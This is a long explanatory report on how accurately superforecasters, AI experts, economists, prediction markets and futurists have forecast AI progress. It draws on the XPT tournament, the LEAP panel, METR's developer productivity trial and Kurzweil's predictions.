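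That last comparison is a little unfair. All four events happened, which favors anyone who gave high probabilities, and the Institute highlighted these results partly because they were surprising. The full set of 38 questions also covered other indicators of AI progress. Still, it is clear enough that both groups underestimated progress on these four, and which group came closer.

The teams' written summaries include some of the reasons for caution. Participants who expected advanced AI to take a long time argued that "scaling laws" might fail, in which case further progress would need new breakthroughs. Scaling laws describe how language models improve as developers give them more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These participants also noted that people had a poor record of forecasting advanced AI. Others replied that recent progress had been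 impressive and had already been faster than predicted, which drew the objection that they were putting too much weight on the last few years.

These arguments were about advanced AI rather than benchmark scores, but someone who doubted scaling would have reason to expect lower scores too. The argument from past failures was weaker than it looked. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky had expected too much too soon, but by the summer of 2022 the most recent mistaken forecasts had underestimated progress.

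The months of discussion didn't produce much agreement either. On the date of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine experts answered, so one or two people changing their minds could account for that growth. The superforecasters moved closer together, but a group can do that, and look more certain, without learning anything new.

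### A tie over 38 questions

Superforecasters did much worse on AI but still matched the experts overall. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between its most and least accurate groups. That is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that small advantages on many questions can offset large losses on a few. On the rough Brier scores above, the superforecasters were worse by about 0.235 on each of four questions, or 0.94 in total. Doing better by only 0.028 on each of the other 34 questions would make up the difference. (The Institute used a different scoring method, so these figures only show the scale.) Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and forecasters who tend to give low probabilities to dramatic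 events gain a small advantage on each of those.

The pattern is clearer on the climate questions, where both groups were too optimistic but the superforecasters were less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

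So superforecasters expected less technological change than specialists did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. The overall tie depends on the mix of questions in the tournament. The specialists would probably have done better overall if there had been more questions on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters if there had been more on green technology. The tie is therefore not good evidence that the groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

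Both groups forecast far better than educated members of the public. The Institute gave some of the questions to such people, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. Individual participants still failed to beat simple forecasts of "no change" or "the trend continues", partly because so many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

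Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if nearly everyone expects too little of language models, the median forecast will be too low as well.

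### One surprise or four?

In the superforecasters' defence, their four errors may have been one mistake counted four times, because the three language-model scores were closely linked and the Olympiad result was probably linked to them too.

The strength of this defence depends on how closely the four results are linked. If they were independent, we could multiply their probabilities. All four together would then have a probability of about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts, which is 65 times as high.

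At the other extreme, the four questions are perfectly correlated and count as one result. The experts' probability was typically about 2.8 times the superforecasters' (the geometric mean of the four ratios), so the evidence would favour the experts by about 2.8 to 1. Between the extremes, if the average correlation is 0.5, the rule of thumb for correlated questions counts the four as about 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio is about 5 to 1.

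The defence therefore removes most of the evidence, but not all of it. Using the ratios of 2.8 and 5, someone who began with no opinion about which group understood AI better should end up between about 74% and 84% confident that the experts did. The independent calculation would suggest near-certainty.

The Olympiad medal also looks like a partly separate surprise. Scores on MMLU had been rising as developers trained larger models on more text. The Olympiad required a system to work through a long, unfamiliar argument and write a complete proof, which developers achieved largely by training models to reason at length before answering. The experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance and the medal only 8.6%, so they evidently didn't expect progress in reading to carry over to Olympiad mathematics.

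A bigger problem for the defence is that something very similar had already happened.

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose research group had helped create the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, commissioned a forecasting contest from Hypermind, which runs prediction contests for money. The forecasters predicted what the best published scores on several benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt described the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

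| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Sarma and colleagues quote Steinhardt as saying that the true scores were in "the far right tail" of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasters had thought scores that high very unlikely. Steinhardt had not expected them either. When he first saw the forecasts in 2021, he thought even the progress they implied for MATH in later years was surprisingly fast.

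The forecasters' large errors were about language models. Progress on a test of video recognition was only slightly faster than they expected, and progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

The miss on MATH was partly bad luck. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a model trained on scientific and mathematical text that Google announced at the very end of June 2022. Until then the best published score had been about 7%. If Google had waited another week, the median forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. A single release can decide this kind of question, so the result of any one question is limited evidence of forecasting skill.

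But the following year's results made bad luck a less convincing excuse. For that year, Steinhardt, an AI researcher who knew the tests well, could also compare Hypermind's paid generalists with his own predictions and with those of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Sarma and colleagues call Hypermind's forecasters superforecasters, though the name usually refers to the people whom the Good Judgment Project selected.

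Minerva came out during the first month of XPT and raised the score on MATH from about 7% to 50%. Participants had until the end of October to take this into account, but they still gave low probabilities to the scores that followed. Anyone could have missed the first jump, but underestimating the same benchmarks again suggests that participants treated it as an exception when it was closer to the new rate of progress.

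Because the questions are linked, one mistaken belief could explain all four of the superforecasters' misses. If so, the misses are weak evidence against their skill in general, but they may well have relied on the same belief in their other AI forecasts, including the ones that nobody can score yet.

### The forecasts that are still open

XPT superforecasters gave a 50% chance that an "advanced AI" system would exist by 2060, and the AI experts gave the same chance for 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. AI systems can now meet the question-answering and programming conditions. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a single system would meet all four conditions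 by 2035.

Participants were also asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters will again do very badly on the log score.

These longer forecasts depend a lot on how the organisers asked. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, using a definition based on AI replacing human labour cheaply. Yet they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say it existed by 2050. The different definitions may explain some of this gap, but they can't explain why the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and only a 3% chance that it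 would do so by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

Such contradictions are not unusual on questions so far from ordinary experience, and the experts contradicted themselves too. Hadshar reports that 36% of experts put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 50% or more, but 61% agreed with a statement that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. Still, superforecasters are known for handling probabilities carefully, and they seem to have failed to do so on these questions.

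The two groups disagreed most about risk. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that have resolved doesn't help settle this disagreement, because it was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

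Accuracy could still be relevant, because scores based on 38 questions depend a good deal on luck, which hides real correlations. Most of the questions also weren't about AI, so a participant could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. A better test would score only the forecasts about AI benchmarks, but those questions are few and linked, so it would be hard to separate foresight from a general tendency to expect a lot from AI.

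Even if the experts clearly won on AI progress, most of the disagreement about risk would remain. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 again, this time assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' figure rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The two groups mostly disagree about what very capable AI would do, and scores on the MATH benchmark have little bearing on that.

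### Crowd platforms

Metaculus and similar sites collect forecasts from a third group, people who weren't selected as experts or superforecasters. When XPT closed, Metaculus users forecast 2028 for a version of advanced AI easier than XPT's and 2040 for a harder one. The superforecasters forecast 2060 for the XPT version. Metaculus's good result in Steinhardt's comparison suggests that its users were right to expect faster progress, at least on benchmarks.

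In October 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a much larger study in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. An earlier version was titled *The knowability of the future*. They collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from a few hours to several years. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%.

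Overall, the platforms were very well calibrated, which Tabarrok (2026) calls no surprise in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. They were already this well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. As a contract neared its end, forecasts improved mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

For technology, however, the platforms set probabilities too high, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study. They also set them too high for military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections. These opposite errors partly cancel when researchers combine all the subjects, much as results on the AI and climate questions did in XPT.

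This is compatible with XPT participants and Hypermind's forecasters expecting too little of AI, because "technology" is a broad category. Many technology questions on these sites are about whether a company will launch a product by some date, and companies are often late. Forecasters can be too optimistic about launch dates and still underestimate how well the next language model will do on a mathematics test. Lowering AI forecasts because of the general result for technology could easily make them worse.

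Other research on these markets doesn't settle the matter either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares calibration by subject on Kalshi and Polymarket, but it groups technology launches with celebrity events and internet memes in a category labelled "Other". That category contains 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, so its calibration doesn't show how well calibrated the markets are on AI.

Good calibration doesn't always make a platform useful either. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) compares two markets on a sport without draws. One gives every team a 50% chance of winning. The other gives one team in each game a 100% chance, and that team loses about 1% of the time. The first market is slightly better calibrated, but only the second helps predict who will win.

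The Brier score captures the difference, because it splits into three parts. Put the forecasts into groups, so that the *n*ₖ forecasts in group *k* all gave the same probability *p*ₖ, and let *o*ₖ be the share of those events that happened. If there are *N* forecasts and *o* is the share of all the events that happened, then:

Brier score = Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² / *N* − Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² / *N* + *o*(1 − *o*)

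The first part is the calibration error, the second measures discrimination and lowers the score, and the third depends only on the events. Decker's first market has a calibration error of zero but does not separate winners from losers at all, so it scores 0.25. His second has a calibration error of 0.0001 and separates them almost completely, so it scores 0.01.

The most informative test of a platform's AI forecasts would be whether it gave higher probabilities to the milestones that AI reached than to those AI didn't reach. Good average calibration across a million forecasts doesn't show this. Steinhardt's comparison comes closer, but it covers only a few benchmarks over a short period.

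## Do economists and computer scientists differ when they answer the same questions?

Economists and computer scientists gave very similar forecasts in the first three surveys of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), although popular accounts of the AI debate often set excited computer scientists against sceptical economists. Both professions answer the same LEAP questions, as do people from the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In a separate trial of AI coding tools, economists and computer scientists predicted a single result and made almost exactly the same mistake.

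### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to recruit the experts whom a policymaker would be most likely to consult. It approached computer scientists who were highly cited or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. It found economists mainly through much-cited papers on AI and technology, conferences on the economics of AI, and the US Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists. It also invited industry staff who had worked on leading models or at well-funded AI companies, and policy researchers from think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. The 339 experts who took part included 12 people from *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI.

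About one in twelve of the economists and computer scientists the Institute invited took part, as did about one in thirty of the industry staff. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The Institute weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, which hardly changed its main results.

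Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. An economist who thinks AI is a fad has little reason to fill in a survey about it every month for three years. Many of LEAP's economists had also chosen to study AI, so they may be closer to computer scientists in outlook than the average economist is.

The 60 superforecasters came from a list kept by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project. Most had earned the title in the original intelligence-agency tournament, and the rest through later results on the company's public forecasting site. The public sample had about 1,400 people, mostly volunteers who had put a lot of effort into the Institute's earlier studies. The Institute weighted their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income, education and party, but the people in the sample are probably still more interested in forecasting than most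 Americans.

Each survey has five or six questions, in which panellists estimate either the probability of an event or a quantity, such as a benchmark score. For a quantity, they usually give three numbers: a middle estimate, a low figure that the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Superforecasters typically spent 90 minutes on a survey and experts 44, although experts are paid $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000. LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy, using proper scoring rules.

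Most questions resolve from outside data, such as published benchmark results. For a few, the Institute will ask the panel itself what has happened, because no outside source could settle questions such as whether AI progress has been "rapid".

### Differences between professions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared four professions, two at a time, on 68 forecasts about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold used. The paper concludes that the professions "largely predict similar futures" and questions the belief that economists are especially sceptical about AI progress.

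A lack of significant differences could also mean that the groups were too small for real differences to show. The second survey, for example, had 60 economists and 63 computer scientists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). With groups of that size, a standard test will usually detect a difference only if a randomly chosen computer scientist would give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen economist at least about 65% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

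Averaged over the same 68 forecasts, a random expert would predict faster progress than a random superforecaster about 55% of the time. If every pair of professions differed by that much, about 60 of the 408 comparisons should have been significant, by a rough calculation that treats every group as having 60 members. About half that many were. So professions probably differ a little, but less than experts and superforecasters do.

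The survey's design may also have made the answers more similar. Everyone saw the same background information and past figures before answering, and people who start from the same number tend to give similar estimates. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the forecasts less independent.

The real disagreement was between individuals. To measure it, the researchers combined all the experts' forecasts on a question into one wide distribution and split its variance (a measure of spread) into two parts:

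total variance = average variance of each person's own forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. To see how this split is calculated, suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance between their estimates is 100 and each expert's own variance is 25, so disagreement accounts for 100 out of 125, or 80%.

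The differences between professions are so small that most of that disagreement must be within them, so knowing that a forecaster is an economist is of little help in predicting what that person expects from AI. A quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. One expert called the panel's scenario of rapid AI progress "unhinged", while another thought there was a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly.

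That result applies to the questions LEAP asked, and most of the early ones were about AI's abilities and adoption. Experts may divide differently over growth and wages. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that disagreement on those topics comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

### Forecasts and outcomes

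Most of LEAP's questions have not resolved, but events have already overtaken several forecasts. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, and the Institute have each published some comparisons of forecasts with outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
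| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert); 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | About 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
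| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | An OpenAI system seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

In every row, events ran ahead of the forecasts or look likely to. But Todd did not choose these questions at random, and he argues that almost everyone underestimated AI, so the table may make the panel look worse than scoring all its forecasts would. Several rows also depend on the same factor, how quickly language models improved at long chains of reasoning.

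FrontierMath gives the clearest result. It consists of original mathematics problems, many of which might take a doctoral student several days. The best AI score was 19% when the panel first answered, and most experts expected it to rise steadily towards a high score around 2030. Only 23% of them gave a median forecast of 90% or more by then, but AI reached that level more than four years early. Members of the public were further off, with a median forecast of 50% for 2030.

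Panellists looking at the same trend made different forecasts. Some noted that models trained to reason at length were new and likely to improve quickly. Others thought the fastest progress was over and scores would soon flatten. Todd expected more than most panellists, but by the end of 2025 AI had already passed the 32% he predicted as the best score for the end of 2026.

The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less precise. This benchmark tests difficult competitive programming, and the panel answered in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, the score that the median expert had expected by the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader pointed out under the Institute's post that the hard section had only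 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. A score of 53% would mean eight. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points, which makes sudden jumps likely. Even 33% is far above the 14% that the median expert expected for 2026.

For the share of work done with AI's help, the mistake may have come from the survey. The survey gave panellists a figure of about 2% of work hours for late 2024, which the researchers who produced it later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who started from 2% and predicted 4% for the end of 2025 was predicting that the share would double. If the true starting point was 4.1%, the share grew by only about 40%, to 5.7%, so the panel overestimated growth even though its forecast was too low.

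METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon by timing skilled people on tasks and finding the task length at which the system succeeds at a given rate. When LEAP asked about time horizons in April 2026, the best system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that took people about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling roughly every seven months, the same pace METR had reported for 2019 to early 2025.

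The same panel was much more cautious about eight-hour tasks, which the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, AI would get there around September 2027. Either the experts expected the old trend to hold for eight months and then slow sharply, or many of them answered the two questions without comparing them. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

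All the groups, including the public, gave similar answers to the Millennium Prize question. Panellists who thought success was likely often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Reporters later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. Sceptics cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. One panellist, a mathematician, wrote that current AI systems could apply known techniques but did not seem capable of deep creative work. The optimists seem to have picked the right problem, but the apparent solution came from OpenAI, not Google DeepMind.

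If the question resolves as "yes" for 2027, the median expert's forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.3. But if LEAP requires the Clay Institute's recognition, the question could resolve as "no" for 2027 even if the 2026 solution is correct, because the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize. Many sceptics gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 partly because of this wait, so they could still get a good score for 2027.

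None of these comparisons separates economists from computer scientists. The Institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores by profession, and its post on the June and July 2026 survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, still reports experts as a single group. Such scores may not show that either profession is clearly more accurate, because if two groups' typical forecasts are nearly the same, their typical errors will be too. Scoring individuals should be more informative, since they disagreed so much.

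### How superforecasters changed their minds

Superforecasters were more cautious than AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and again at the start of LEAP. The two groups' LEAP forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, but when they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. The main exception was medicine. Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

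By the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the superforecasters had almost caught up. LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

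| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. The outcome superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

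On some questions the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. They gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts' date was 2030. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrived before 2100, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. LEAP defined this as a commercially available system that could beat a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question would resolve when more than half the panel agreed that such a system existed.

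Those dates make the forecasts sound earlier than they were, because the dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would not reach 50% until roughly 2057, judging by the experts' estimates for later years.

These dates are hard to compare with the superforecasters' date of 2060 in the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition. The importance question gives better evidence that the superforecasters changed their minds, because many of the same people answered it twice. They moved in the direction that the benchmark results supported. But they started below the experts and so had more room to move, which means the size of the change doesn't prove that they learn faster.

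### A question about votes

One of LEAP's best-known early results was wrong as first reported. The first survey set out three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI was a useful assistant, and the "moderate" scenario fell between the two. The Institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

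The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how probable each scenario was. Critics pointed out in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster might expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

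The vote share a forecaster expects for a scenario can be far from the probability they give it. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress so obvious that 90% of the panel will vote for it, and an 80% chance of something slower, in which case 5% will. Her average expected vote for the rapid scenario is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%, which is close to her real probability of 20%. Ben is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 22% of panellists to vote for "rapid". He also answers 22%, although he thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose that scenario. If Anna had given the single most likely vote share instead of the average, she would have answered 5%.

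The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and the launch post. According to the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute can eventually check this forecast by asking the panel, but it is not an estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2030.

A second objection was that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. The Institute replied that the question asked only for the best match, so "slow" also covered slower outcomes, and it agreed to make this clearer. The software part of the slow scenario looks less demanding now than it did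 in 2025, because METR's time horizon has risen so quickly.

On this question, the public predicted a larger vote for the rapid scenario than experts did, 26% against 23%, although they expected less progress on most specific measures. People who aren't sure how to divide 100% among three options may give each one close to a third, which would raise the figure for any option they think unlikely. LEAP's questions about particular scores and dates are better evidence of what people expect.

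### Would AI make programmers faster?

In 2025 METR asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result of a randomised trial that tested whether AI tools helped programmers finish real work sooner (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they would have done anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took about two hours on average. Before starting, the developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI.

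METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens, reported how long they took and were paid $150 an hour. Because METR randomised tasks rather than people, it could compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

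| Who | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' prediction before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the economists expected 61 minutes with it and the machine-learning experts expected 62. The measured result implies 119 minutes, nearly twice as long as either group predicted. The developers also expected AI to save time, but less than the other two groups did, and they still believed it had saved them time after finishing their tasks.

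METR found several explanations that fit its data. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so they needed less help than most programmers would. The projects were large and had unwritten standards that weren't available to the AI tools. Developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the code they accepted.

The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% more time to 39% more. The result also applies to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, and about half of them had not used Cursor before. Still, both professions forecast a saving of nearly 40%, which is far outside the interval, so they were clearly wrong about this trial. One trial can't establish whether economists or machine-learning experts are better at predicting AI's effects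 in general, but both made the same error when shown the same study design.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that it could no longer get a reliable answer this way. Developers had come to depend on AI so much that some refused to take part if they might have to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks AI helped with most. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have changed who joined.

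The raw results were nevertheless more favourable to AI than those of the first trial. Developers who returned from that trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. Both professions had predicted a reduction of about 38% for the tools of early 2025, which is the most favourable end of the returning developers' interval.

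LEAP's panellists underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, but the economists and machine-learning experts in METR's trial overestimated how much it would help in practical work. A benchmark problem comes with everything needed to solve it and an answer that a computer can check. In the trial, a developer had to fit the AI's code into a project with over a million lines and satisfy colleagues who would review it. Someone could therefore judge correctly how fast the models were improving but still misjudge how much time they would save.

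### An economics exam and a virology test

A much smaller test is a bet between Bryan Caplan, the economist who thought Tetlock had judged experts too harshly, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher. In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course at George Mason University, and it got a D. He then bet Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI system would get As on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Caplan had a long, unbroken record of winning public bets, mostly by betting that dramatic things would not happen.

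In March 2023 GPT-4 took the same midterm and earned an A. Caplan had given AI six years to meet the full conditions of the bet, and he lost years before the deadline. He knew how hard the exam was, because he had written it and graded the answers himself, but he misjudged how quickly the next model would improve on the one he had tested.

The bet is weak evidence about economists. Caplan chose it because he was unusually sceptical, and plenty of computer scientists would have taken his side in January 2023. Even odds show only that he thought his chance of losing was below 50%, not whether it was 5% or 40%. Still, his habit of betting against dramatic change had served him well on other subjects but failed on this one, much as superforecasters' low probabilities had failed on AI benchmarks in 2022.

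Specialists in another field made a similar error with more at stake. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of whether language models might help people cause an epidemic, which collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and many include images. Its makers designed it to test knowledge that scientists usually pick up by working in a lab and can't easily find online. Expert virologists scored about 22% on average, even on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

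Most forecasters in both groups expected that AI would not match the team until after 2030. Further testing found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, only months after the forecasts. The biologists knew how difficult the laboratory problems were, and the superforecasters had good records on other subjects, but neither group generally expected AI to match the team so soon.

The error affects how to read the same experts' risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and said this would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most of the experts expected that in the 2030s, so they thought the higher figure was at least five years away. By their own reasoning, it applied from spring 2025 unless developers and governments added new safeguards.

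## Have futurists, scenario writers and AI company leaders done better?

Biologists, economists and superforecasters mostly expected too little from AI. A few people who write detailed AI scenarios with specific dates have forecast its abilities unusually well, and the heads of AI companies have recently been more accurate than their critics expected. Futurists and company heads have a reputation for promising too much too soon, which the older futurists at least partly earned.

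### Ray Kurzweil's two report cards

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in a long series of short statements. Few futurists have made so many predictions that can be checked. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of the 147 he counted, he judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. He judged another 17 partly correct and three wrong. If the first two groups count as successes, he scored 86%.

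Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of predictions about human-level AI, split the same chapter into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. About 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. More than half of their ratings were "false", not counting "weakly false".

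Words such as "most" and "commonly" probably explain much of the gap between 86% and 42%. Computers could take dictation in 2009, but hardly anyone wrote that way. A grader who asks whether the technology existed will therefore mark more predictions correct than one who asks whether it had become normal. Hostility to Kurzweil is a less likely explanation, because Armstrong found many of his volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum where many people share Kurzweil's general outlook.

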